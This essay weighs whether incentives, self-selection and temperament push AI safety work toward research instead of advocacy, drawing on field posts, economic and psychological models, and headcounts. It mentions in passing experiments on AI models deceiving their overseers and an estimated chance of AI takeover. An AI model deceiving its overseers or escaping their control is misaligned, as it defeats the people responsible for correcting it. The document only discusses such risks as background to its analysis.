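# Do career incentives and temperament push AI safety toward research and away from action?

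## The claim that AI safety favours research, and who makes it

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some of that harm already occurs. *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources of a review by independent experts, lists malicious use, such as cyberattacks, and systems that malfunction. Many people entered the field because they worried that future AI systems, more capable than humans, would escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. Technical AI safety studies the systems themselves, including how to train them to behave as intended and test them for dangerous abilities. AI governance is work on the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI.

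The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety and policy staff. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR run technical studies, and the Centre for the Governance of AI publishes on policy. Universities host research groups, and governments have set up their own bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office.

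Companies and governments pay their own staff, but most of the nonprofits depend on philanthropy, and a few donors supply most of it. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) gave about $409 million in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grant platform that itself funds the field. The technology news site TNW reported that Coefficient's own money comes overwhelmingly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025, but Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026. The July edition of the *Bulletin* remarked that all the other big funders had been in the field for a long time.

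AI safety nonprofits often share several donors. The research organisation FAR.AI named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). With so few sources of money, a few grantmakers' preferences could plausibly shape what the whole field does.

### Research, advocacy and quiet policy work

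Research is work whose main product is knowledge or written analysis. It includes running experiments on whether a model will deceive its overseers and writing a think-tank paper on which AI systems a law should cover.

Advocacy is work that mainly aims to persuade decision-makers or the public, through lobbying, campaigning, media work or protest. Samuel Buteau does this work for ControlAI, a campaign organisation. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reports in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that Buteau, working alone on the Canadian Parliament, formed a cross-party group of members who publicly signed ControlAI's statement, and that hearings on the risks of superintelligence followed. Segerie admires the campaign and heads CeSIA, a French think tank that does similar advocacy.

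Quiet policy work means drafting, advising and negotiating inside or close to institutions, without public campaigning. One example is an official settling the wording of a code of practice with AI companies. Segerie's *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) contrasts this insider work, in ministerial cabinets and international bodies, with the "outsider game" of press coverage, statements and open letters.

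Many jobs don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Someone who founds a research institute spends the day hiring and raising money and may write no research, though the institute exists to produce it. Segerie founded ML4Good, a series of training camps whose former students now work at government institutes and research programmes, and this could count as research, action or neither. A ministry adviser's work is also hard to classify, because the adviser writes analysis that the public never sees in order to change the minister's mind. Even a technical paper can serve two purposes. Segerie shows policymakers an experiment on misbehaving AI agents in every presentation because he finds nothing else as persuasive.

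The size of any shortage of advocates depends on how advocacy is defined. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work, interviewed about 30 people in 2025, mostly about the UK, and concluded that too few people do public-facing advocacy. It defines advocacy as any activity aimed at influencing decisions in political, economic and social institutions, including public education and writing policy recommendations. Many think-tank staff are already advocates by that definition, but there are far fewer advocates if policy papers count as research.

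### Four claims in one

Critics say that people worried about AI drift into research because it is safer for a career, easier to fund, less risky for a reputation and more congenial to people who like intellectual work. The complaint sounds like a single claim, but it has four links:

1. The field leans toward research.
2. The lean is larger than the merits justify, so that some of the people and money now in research would do more good elsewhere.
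3. Rewards and selection cause the lean. Pay, prestige, job security and grants draw people to research (an incentive effect), or the field attracts, admits and keeps people already inclined that way (a selection effect).
4. Changing the rewards or the selection would change what people do.

In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe put the ratio in American AI governance at more than three researchers for every advocate (3.6 in his detailed count). This ratio shows only that the field leans toward research. A field that had divided its labour perfectly could have the same ratio. Medicine, for example, has many more scientists than lobbyists, and nobody infers a mistake from that alone.

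To show that AI safety leans too far toward research, a critic has to compare how much one more advocate would add with how much one more researcher would add, rather than compare their average achievements. The best safety research may have been worth more than all the lobbying so far, yet another lobbyist could still add more now than another researcher. It is also possible that lobbying has achieved more so far but another researcher would now add more.

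Even if the comparison favoured advocacy, the field might have made an honest mistake. A funder who overestimates the danger of clumsy campaigning will fund too much research even if prestige and job security play no part. Conversely, status and steady grants might draw people into research, and the resulting division of labour might still happen to be right. Evidence that researchers are better rewarded therefore does little to show whether there are too many of them.

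Proving why AI safety favours research would not guarantee a remedy. If money draws people into research, better-paid lobbying jobs should draw some of them out. If the field has mostly attracted people who prefer reading and experiments to meetings, few of them may take those jobs, and those who do may do them badly. Recruiting different people would then matter more than paying the current ones differently.

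### From "buying time" to "political will"

Most people who make this critique have worked on, or sought funding for, the kind of work they want more of, and many who respond to it are researchers. This doesn't make either side wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely the parts of each argument that an outsider can check.

An early and much-discussed version appeared in November 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety debate strategy. In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez proposed that 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers (those who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) should work on delaying dangerous AI and making its developers more cautious. They believed that about 20 per cent were doing so. One of their reasons was that a year's delay gives the whole field another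 year to solve the problem. Another was that many people would be better at buying time than at alignment research, where they believed talent varies greatly. They found it plausible that the best researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher who delays dangerous AI by a year gives these much more productive researchers another year to work.

Several of the proposal's "buying time" projects were themselves research, such as tests for dangerous abilities and papers that demonstrated abstract worries on real systems, so it did not set research against action in the way later critics would. Nor did its argument depend on careerism. The closest it came was its authors' admission that they had nearly always urged technically minded newcomers to work on the core problems of alignment. That is first-hand evidence that advice steers people, though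 from only three advisers. They also had a stake in the change, since they had drawn up lists of buying-time projects and invited readers to contact them about the work.

The post got a cool reception. In a comment on Akash Wasil's copy of it on another forum (2022), Linch compared perhaps 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI. By this naive estimate, buying time is a hundred times less efficient on average, so a person would need to be a hundred times better at it than at safety research to justify switching. The estimate assumes that someone must slow each of the 30,000 individually, but a decision by the head of one laboratory could make that unnecessary. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who debated Larsen over the post, made a similar point but remained sceptical. He thought general outreach to company staff had low value, and that most of the gain lay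 in working out which people had to make which decisions.

Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen's *Ways to buy time* (2022) appeared a week after the first post. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, responded to its call to move researchers by saying he was "quite a bit more pessimistic", and his comment scored higher than the post. Segerie later wrote that people in 2022 believed outreach backfires when done badly, and that it would be done badly. He considers that belief reasonable given the evidence at the time.

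In a sequence of seven posts in 2025, Green-Lowe also explained why he thought AI safety favours research. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy organisation in Washington that has since closed, and the opening post was partly an appeal for donations. He described the value of governance work as roughly Q × P, the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind them, so that even excellent ideas achieve almost nothing when P is near zero.

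The formula supports having some advocates better than it supports making them the majority. If quality and power each rose in proportion to headcount, ten people split evenly between research and advocacy would score 25, while a seven-three split in either direction would score 21. Green-Lowe needs two more claims to argue for a majority. He regards research as a support task whose value depends on how many advocates use it, much as a building crew of two has little use for a full-time surveyor. He also thinks the field has largely finished the abstract research it needed. A reader who doubts that the important policy questions have been answered can accept the formula and still reject his conclusion.

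Green-Lowe blamed this on the funders. He argued that they are staffed mostly by academic researchers and so fail to see the value of advocacy, and that their procedures for judging grants are too informal. He had seen the process first-hand, but as a disappointed applicant, since most of the field's institutional funders had turned his organisation down.

In 2025 Christopher Clay traced the cause to an earlier stage of people's careers, arguing that most AI safety training programmes select and produce researchers, who go on to fill management and advocacy posts that require other talents. He had completed a selective fellowship for pre-university students, then spent six months applying to others without success. He based his argument on about thirty hours of investigation and on conversations with people in the field, rated his confidence as medium at best, and was looking for collaborators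 to continue the work. In the LessWrong discussion *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* (2025), one participant attributed the shortage of governance work to a lack of advanced training and to technical people who would not reconsider their careers or did not know how to, rather than to rewards.

Segerie's post of July 2026 makes the fullest case. He argues that many useful safety measures are already known but go unused, because most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He proposes changing the ratio in American AI governance from 3.6 researchers per advocate to one per advocate, or even to one for every three advocates. He acknowledges that his own position is "either a conflict of interest or two years of data".

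To show the value of political will, Segerie cites an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as now and about 7 per cent under a strong, enforced international agreement, though he later raised the second figure to 19 per cent. To justify moving staff into advocacy, one would also need to know how much political will an extra advocate produces. Segerie cites experimental evidence that ten-minute doorstep conversations shift attitudes by about 0.08 of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. He takes this as a reason to have the conversation many times, though a sceptic could take it as a reason to spend the money on something else.

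Segerie had to narrow his claim that few people raise the gravest risks. He had searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in one. A reader then used an AI model to check the submissions for meaning and found that 108, about 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something like it. Segerie kept the claim that under 1 per cent speak of extinction or human disempowerment. He attributes part of the silence to self-censorship, including his own, since CeSIA had removed the page about risks from its website. If he is right, some of the shortfall comes from advocates' unwillingness to speak about these risks, and hiring more advocates would not fix that part.

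Segerie briefly explains why the field favours research. He says research carries status that persuasion lacks: "There is no h-index for minds changed", a reference to the score that ranks academics by their citations. Research is also safer to fund, because a failed paper wastes some money while a failed campaign can turn AI policy into a partisan fight. But a grantmaker who avoids campaigns may be protecting a reputation or may be judging that risk correctly, and the grants would look the same either way. Segerie suspects that new research organisations find money more easily than new advocacy groups, and he gives the Center for AI Policy as an example. He adds that he does not know why grantmakers refused to fund it, and that their reasons may have been good.

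## How rewards and self-selection could tilt a field toward research

A field can come to favour one kind of work even if nobody in it planned that. Economists have modelled how pay and reputation steer people from one task to another, and psychologists have studied how organisations fill up with similar people. They were not writing about AI safety and have no stake in its disputes. Their models show how, and under what conditions, rewards or selection could tilt a field toward research, but not whether either has done so in AI safety.

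### Rewards for measurable work

If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers have a reason to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The burden of the work, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. The employer can measure only the results of t₂ and pays a wage of αx + β, where x is measured performance, α the bonus rate and β a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that people enjoy working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed salary still does some work.

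Their example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the renovation is worthless. If the owner offers even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all the effort into speed and neglects detail. Without a bonus, the builder is equally happy to spend time on either task and will follow the owner's wishes. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum, even though the owner could measure punctuality.

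A policy analyst at a think tank has a similar choice between writing papers and talking to officials. Funders can count papers, but they can rarely tell whether a conversation changed an official's mind. If papers bring in the next grant, the analyst has a reason to write another paper instead of meeting with an official, even if funders value both.

This effect is weaker when one task makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should then reward the measurable task more strongly. Writing a paper on how to test AI models may prepare an analyst to brief an official about it, so rewards for papers could also lead to more briefings.

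Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. AI safety already does this in part, because research institutes and campaign groups employ different people. But the bias may reappear when a funder chooses between an institute and a campaign group. The model does not describe that choice, since it covers one employer and its workers.

Work other than research can also be measurable. A campaign can count the members of parliament who signed its statement, while a theorist may spend two years on a problem and have little to show for it. A funder who rewarded countable results would favour the campaign. The model supports the critics only to the extent that funders find research easier to measure than advocacy, as Segerie implied they do in the remark about the h-index.

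### Reputation and blame

People also work to build a reputation, even when nobody pays them a bonus. In Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), a manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and employers see only the total, so the manager works harder to look talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, but the manager keeps up the effort because slackening would look like a lack of talent. The incentive is strongest early in a career, when employers know least about the person, and it grows when output is a more accurate sign of talent. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some of the mathematics in this part of the paper and left its results qualitatively the same.

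Newcomers who want to prove themselves are likely to prefer work that others can judge and credit to them. A paper carries its authors' names, and other researchers can check it. It is much harder to tell how much one member of a coalition contributed to a new law.

Holmstrom's analysis of risk gives the critics less support. Suppose, using invented numbers, that employers see a 50 per cent chance that a manager is talented. Projects succeed 80 per cent of the time under a talented manager and 40 per cent under an untalented one. A success raises the employers' estimate to 67 per cent and a failure lowers it to 25 per cent. Since 60 per cent of projects succeed overall, the average estimate afterwards is still 50 per cent. The project puts the manager's reputation at risk without improving it on average, so a risk-averse manager would rather propose nothing. A manager who has to propose something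 prefers a project that could fail for reasons beyond anyone's control.

By that standard, advocacy could be the safer career, because a failed campaigner can blame an election or a hostile lobby, while a weak paper reflects directly on its author. But research is the safer career if people hold campaigners personally responsible for making things worse.

The problem grows when managers can't prove how promising a project looked at the start. Observers assume that anyone who went ahead had good grounds, so they treat failure as a sign of poor judgement. Managers then drop borderline projects, so observers expect even more of the remaining ones. In Holmstrom's example, the only equilibrium is that nobody invests. Holmstrom also gives reasons why the problem might be milder in practice. For example, a manager whom employers undervalue may take risks to prove them wrong, and an outsider to AI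 safety might choose a bold campaign for the same reason.

Fear of blame can also change a grantmaker's decision. In this invented example, a success is worth +10 and a backfire, such as a partisan fight over AI, is worth −10.

- Research succeeds 10 per cent of the time and never backfires, so a research grant is worth 0.10 × 10 = 1.0.
- Advocacy succeeds 20 per cent of the time and backfires 5 per cent of the time, so an advocacy grant is worth 0.20 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5.

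Advocacy is the better grant. But if the grantmaker's colleagues and critics remember a backfire three times as strongly as a success, the advocacy grant is worth only 0.20 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.5 to the grantmaker personally, which is less than the research grant. Research becomes the better personal choice once a backfire counts more than twice as much as a success.

Other changes to the example produce exactly the same number:

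| How the grantmaker sees the choice | Research | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts successes and backfires equally | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Counts blame for a backfire three times | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gets only half the credit when advocacy succeeds, because others also worked on the law | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sincerely believes that advocacy backfires 15 per cent of the time | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The last three grantmakers would make identical grants. Fear of blame or lack of credit would be an incentive effect, but a belief that advocacy often backfires would support the merit explanation, the view that the field favours research because research is the better use of its people and money. Even the triple penalty could be an honest judgement. If one disastrous campaign made ministers refuse to meet any other AI safety group, the damage might well be −30, and the grantmaker would be right to count it.

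Grantmakers may also copy one another. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own information, which can be rational for the manager but inefficient for society. Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required good managers to receive similar information, so that agreement looks like a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the paper, showed that herding arises in the same model without that condition, except in special cases.

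Because AI safety has so few large funders, one funder's early preference for research could spread to the rest. But such herding doesn't inherently favor research. If a leading funder switched to advocacy, others might follow with just as little thought.

### Who enters and who stays

Selection could tilt the field toward research even if every job offered the same rewards. The psychologist Ben Schneider set out the best-known model of this in a 1987 address. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises it as a process in which organisations attract and select people who resemble their members, while those who don't fit in leave. Over time the members become psychologically alike. An AI safety institute whose founders loved abstract argument could end up with staff who love it too, even if nobody decided to keep campaigners out.

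Evidence on the model is mixed. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998) compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that personality differed by organisation and by industry, though a statistical test can detect small differences in a sample that large. D'amato and Michaelides later found that people's personality profiles agreed by only 10 to 39 per cent within organisations. They concluded that organisations may be less homogeneous than earlier work suggested.

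Tests of the separate stages have found less support. *Do People Make the Place* followed people choosing between job offers from the same two organisations. It reports that those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement but in no other need measured, which is weak support for the attraction stage. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no support for the idea that departures make an organisation's members more alike.

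Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 workers in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level* and found that people have similar personalities within occupations as well as within organisations. Jackson and Chung warn that researchers who don't record occupation may attribute the effects of occupational groups to personality. If AI safety staff turned out to be unusually fond of abstract problems, they might simply resemble programmers and academics in general. A fair test would compare them with people in the same occupations outside the field.

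Entry requirements can shape a field's skills even when personality plays no part. Imagine a fellowship that admits the top 5 per cent of applicants on research skill. Suppose also that research and advocacy skill both follow a bell curve and that the correlation between them is 0.3, so that people who are good at one tend to be only slightly better at the other. All these numbers are invented. The successful applicants will average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on research skill. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of people on a bell curve lie within one of the mean.) To get their average advocacy skill, one multiplies by the correlation:

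0.3 × 2.06 = 0.62 standard deviations above the mean.

The fellows are therefore better advocates than the typical applicant, but much worse than the people an equally selective advocacy fellowship would have chosen, who would average 2.06. About one fellow in seven would have qualified for both fellowships, so the research fellowship would reject about six in seven of the best advocates, even if nobody had a low opinion of advocacy.

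A field that recruited the fellows for both kinds of work would lose much less if the correlation were 0.7, because they would then average 1.44 on advocacy skill. The loss matters only if the fellowship is the main way into the field. Where campaign groups do their own recruiting, the best advocates can join through them.

A modest difference in temperament can have a large effect on who takes up demanding work. Psychologists call a person's enjoyment of effortful thinking "need for cognition". Suppose, again with invented figures, that two groups have equal size and spread, but one averages 0.4 standard deviations higher on this trait. Suppose also that only people at least 2 standard deviations above the lower group's mean would be happy in a research career. About 5.5 per cent of the higher group and 2.3 per cent of the lower group would meet that threshold, so among the people suited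 to research, the higher group would outnumber the lower by about 2.4 to 1.

The ratio would be only 1.3 with a cutoff at the lower group's average, and about 3.5 with a cutoff of 3. A small average difference on a personality survey could therefore matter a great deal if research careers suit only people at the extreme, but very little if they suit almost anyone. Surveying people already in the field is also a problem, because years of research may have strengthened their taste for hard thinking.

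Explanations based on temperament also call for general caution. *Individuals Matter but the Situation's the Thing* (Weber, 2019) describes the "fundamental attribution error", in which observers tend to attribute too much of other people's behaviour to personal traits and too little to the situation. Someone who sees a room full of AI researchers may conclude that they are bookish by nature, when they simply took the jobs on offer.

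### Preference for people and projects like one's own

Recruiters may prefer candidates who resemble them even when the resemblance has little to do with the job. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for elite investment banks, law firms and consultancies, and spent nine months observing recruitment at one firm. More than half of the evaluators ranked "fit" as the most important criterion at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication. By fit they usually meant similar leisure interests, experiences and self-presentation. Many judged fit by comparing candidates with themselves, and about four-fifths asked themselves something like whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate.

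At the firm that Rivera observed, a candidate did well on the test case, but a manager argued against him for seeming "too intellectual", citing his interest in eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film. Interviewers at a research institute might have favoured him for the same reason. When people prefer to hire others like themselves, an organisation tends to keep its existing character. This could help explain why a field that began with researchers kept hiring them, but not why it began with them.

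The comparison with AI safety is loose. Rivera's evaluators thought their work needed little specialised skill and that the firm could train new staff, which left plenty of room for personal taste in hiring. An institute that needs someone to run experiments on language models may have less room for it.

Grantmakers could favour familiar projects in the same way. A 2009 study by Lamont, cited by Rivera, found that scholars on fellowship panels were more likely to recommend proposals close to their own research interests. But *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so switching to impartial reviewers might have made the decisions worse.

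Some evidence points the opposite way. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned reviewers to research proposals at a leading university, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers were harsher on work close to their own, perhaps because specialists see flaws that outsiders miss. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) also notes the experiment's result.

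These studies compare only research proposals, so their findings may not apply to choices between research and campaigns. Even if Green-Lowe is right about the funders' academic staff, Li's result suggests that replacing them with campaigners would be a poor remedy, since the campaigners would know less about the research. Adding people with campaign experience to judge the advocacy proposals would supply the missing knowledge, but also introduce some bias toward advocacy.

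### Motivated reasoning on both sides

People engaged in motivated reasoning ask for less evidence when they like a conclusion. They may be sincere, unlike someone who consciously chooses research to protect a career. A researcher who enjoys experiments and finds protests embarrassing may accept the first plausible story about a campaign that backfired, but want controlled trials before believing that any campaign worked. An activist who thrives on urgency may dismiss a careful study as delay and take a minister's polite reply as progress.

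Researchers and activists can each arrive at estimates that favour their own work because the important numbers are so uncertain. In the grantmaking example, advocacy was worth 1.5 and research 1.0. A researcher who raises the chance of backfire from 5 to 15 per cent makes research the better grant. An activist who ignores backfires and raises the chance of success to 30 per cent doubles the value of advocacy to 3.0. Either estimate would be hard to disprove, since nobody can run the same national campaign a hundred times and count the results.

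Pointing out the other side's motives therefore doesn't settle much. Better evidence of motivated reasoning would be a double standard, such as accepting an anecdote about a failed campaign but rejecting an equally good one about a success. Another sign would be if people's estimates of the risk that advocacy will backfire regularly changed after they moved between research and advocacy, without new evidence.

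### What each explanation predicts

The best evidence for choosing between the incentive effect, the selection effect and the merit explanation would come from cases where one cause changes and the others stay much the same. Such cases will be rare, because the causes can work together. For example, grants can create research jobs, which attract people who like research, and those people can later become grantmakers who sincerely judge research to be more valuable. The predictions below describe what one would expect if a single explanation accounted for most of the tilt toward research.

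| Evidence | Incentive effect | Selection effect | Merit explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people wanted before they entered the field | Many were open to advocacy and turned to research for the pay, security or prestige | Most already preferred research, or had the skills that entry tests reward | People were open to either and chose research after comparing the likely benefits |
| Pay and grants for advocacy rise, but the case for it stays the same | Existing researchers move into advocacy | Few researchers move, and newcomers fill the posts or the posts stay empty | Few people move, because research still looks more useful |
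| The case for advocacy becomes stronger, but rewards stay the same | People agree with the new arguments but stay where they are | Few existing staff move, because they dislike the work or lack the skills | People and money move toward advocacy |
| Training programmes start to admit people for advocacy skill | The new entrants drift into research, where the rewards are | More entrants become and remain advocates | The new entrants tend to choose research once they know the evidence |
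| How grantmakers decide | They avoid advocacy that they privately expect to do more good, and fund more of it when nobody will blame them | They rate familiar kinds of work more highly even when their own reputations are safe | They give similar answers in private and in public, and their estimates of success and backfire prove roughly right |
| Temperament of researchers and advocates | Similar before they entered the field | Different before they entered, even within the same occupation | No clear prediction |

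## Counts of researchers and advocates, and what field leaders say they want

Nobody keeps a register of people working in AI safety, so the available figures come from individuals who searched organisations' websites and judged for themselves who does what. Green-Lowe's appears to be the only count that directly compares researchers with advocates, and it covers only AI governance in the United States.

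### Green-Lowe's count of American AI governance

In 2025 Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 full-time-equivalent advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He based the estimate on the public websites of organisations he knew, with some help from LinkedIn. He compiled the list of organisations in a few hours, but expected it to be reasonably complete because he had spent three years networking in the field.

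He classified people mainly by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He classified managers by what their staff did, splitting them evenly between the two groups where necessary. He divided support and fundraising staff in proportion to each organisation's mix of research and advocacy. He counted anyone who seemed to work on AI governance only part of the time as half a person.

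Green-Lowe left out several large groups:

- technical safety researchers
- government employees, because they are not supposed to campaign for particular policies
- professors with no tie to a research, policy or advocacy organisation, and most students
- staff of organisations that focus on recruitment, fundraising, conferences or building up the field
- people who would leave all decisions about AI to individual companies.

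The people who remained all seemed to Green-Lowe to support some kind of active AI governance, but they did not have to worry about human extinction or describe their work as AI safety. His ratio therefore covers a wider group than critics usually have in mind, and the ratio for only those who fear a catastrophe could be higher or lower.

He has not published the list. Some organisations in Washington present themselves as mainstream think tanks and prefer a low profile, and he feared that naming them would distract from his argument. He offered to show the list to people who had a specific objection and gave their real names. Outsiders can't check his individual classifications, but they could repeat the count using the same public pages. He was confident that the true ratio, by his method, was between 3 and 4.

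### How much the ratio depends on his choices

Green-Lowe wanted the field to move people from research into advocacy, and one of his counting choices favoured that conclusion. He left out the ten staff of his own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, because he expected them to need jobs in other fields soon. Counting them as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. The organisation did close, but its staff were working as advocates when he made the count.

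Another choice, leaving out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, weakened his case. He excluded this research group, which studies trends in AI, because it mostly forecasts what AI will be able to do and does not analyse how to govern it. Counting its staff as researchers raises the ratio to 4.0.

He also considered researchers who do some advocacy themselves. Suppose they spend 10 per cent of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professionals, who get more practice and have better contacts. About 20 full-time equivalents then leave the research column and about 10 enter the advocacy column, which gives a ratio of just under 3. Green-Lowe thought these assumptions somewhat generous. Someone who thinks them stingy can try 30 per cent:

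| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding the Center for AI Policy's 10 staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Adding Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Adding both | 224.5 | 65.75 | 3.4 |
| Researchers spend 10 per cent of their time on advocacy, at half effectiveness | 182.3 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
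| Researchers spend 30 per cent of their time on advocacy, at half effectiveness | 141.8 | 86.1 | 1.6 |

Researchers would have to spend about 48 per cent of their time on advocacy to make the research and advocacy totals equal, or 36 per cent if they were as good at it as professional advocates. The average policy researcher is unlikely to do that much.

Classification mistakes could more easily change the size of the ratio than reverse it. If 30 of the 202.5 researchers were advocates with misleading job titles, the ratio would fall from 3.6 to 2. About 73 such mistakes would bring it to one to one. American AI governance therefore almost certainly employs more researchers than advocates, but the exact ratio is much less certain.

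Job titles are an especially poor guide to behind-the-scenes policy work. A think-tank analyst who spends most of the week advising a federal agency counts as a researcher, and the official who receives the advice isn't counted. The ratio of researchers to advocates is therefore good evidence that the field has few professional campaigners and lobbyists, but weaker evidence that few people are trying to influence the government.

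The research column also mixes different kinds of work. Green-Lowe distinguishes between people who draft bills, people who comment on policy ideas, and people who make general forecasts. He believes most of the research is abstract, but he cites example papers and doesn't count how many people do each kind of work. If many of the 202.5 researchers were drafting bills that lobbyists could use the following month, the ratio of researchers to advocates would be less worrying.

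Researchers and advocates are both few compared with business lobbyists. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 6,110 lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington in 2025, up from 1,672 at the end of 2022, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce alone had 91, more than all the advocates in Green-Lowe's count. Of the 100 organisations that hired the most AI lobbyists, 91 were corporations or their trade groups.

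These figures aren't directly comparable. A lobbyist who raised AI once among twenty subjects may count as a full AI lobbyist, and much of the growth came from fights over data centres and energy. Still, the comparison can support either side of the argument. Lawmakers who hear mainly from companies might learn a lot from a few more safety advocates, but thirty extra people might also go unnoticed among six thousand.

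### Headcounts for the whole field

In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had roughly 600 full-time equivalents worldwide in technical AI safety and 500 in everything else. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he called an intuitive guess for each one.

McAleese did not set out to compare researchers with advocates, but he published his list and gave each non-technical organisation a label. In the version with 45 such organisations and 489 staff, the labels add up as follows:

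| Label | Organisations | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 |
| Research | 17 | 161 |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 |
| Whistleblower support and watchdogs | 2 | 6 |

If forecasting counts as research, these organisations have 2.3 researchers for every advocate. But the largest label, governance, covers regulators such as the European Union's AI Office, policy teams inside AI companies, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which mainly produces research. Counting the Centre's 40 staff as researchers raises the ratio to 2.8. Counting everyone under the governance label as a researcher would raise it to 5.1, but would misclassify officials who enforce a law.

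The two counts also differ in how they treat some organisations. McAleese labelled all 18 staff of The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, as advocates, whereas Green-Lowe had counted a few of them as researchers. If all 18 were researchers, the ratio of researchers to advocates would rise from 2.3 to 3.3. The ratio is too sensitive to the classification of one small nonprofit to support fine judgements about the right balance.

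The lean toward research is much stronger when technical safety is included, with advocacy organisations having about 7 per cent of the field's staff and about ten researchers for every advocate. Technical researchers belong in the comparison if the complaint is that people worried about AI choose research of any kind over action, but not if it is only that policy people write papers and never meet legislators. Critics who quote the figure of 3.6 and then talk about the whole field are combining the two complaints.

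People who knew some of the organisations said that some of McAleese's figures were too low and others too high. He had listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, but a member of the group put the number at about 18. He had listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that only perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of highly advanced AI. Readers also pointed out that he had missed Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. Leaving out those academics probably undercounts researchers more than advocates, since universities are unlikely to employ lobbyists.

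An older estimate suggests that the field used to lean even further toward technical research. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated that about 400 people worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. Hilton wrote for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that has encouraged people to enter the field. About three-quarters of the 400 did technical research, and the rest were divided between governance research and advocacy. Even if advocates were half of the rest, there would have been only about 50 of them.

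McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022. By his figures, technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew fivefold, so the ratio between them fell from 3 to about 1.2. Part of this change comes from counting more organisations rather than from new jobs, since his later count also raised his estimates for earlier years. Most of the new non-technical staff did not become campaigners. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300 over the same period.

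Nobody seems to have repeated either count in 2026. The closest is a rough estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, of about 373 safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4 per cent of their workforce. That includes around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. McAleese had put OpenAI's safety staff at 25, with 15 in technical roles and 10 in governance.

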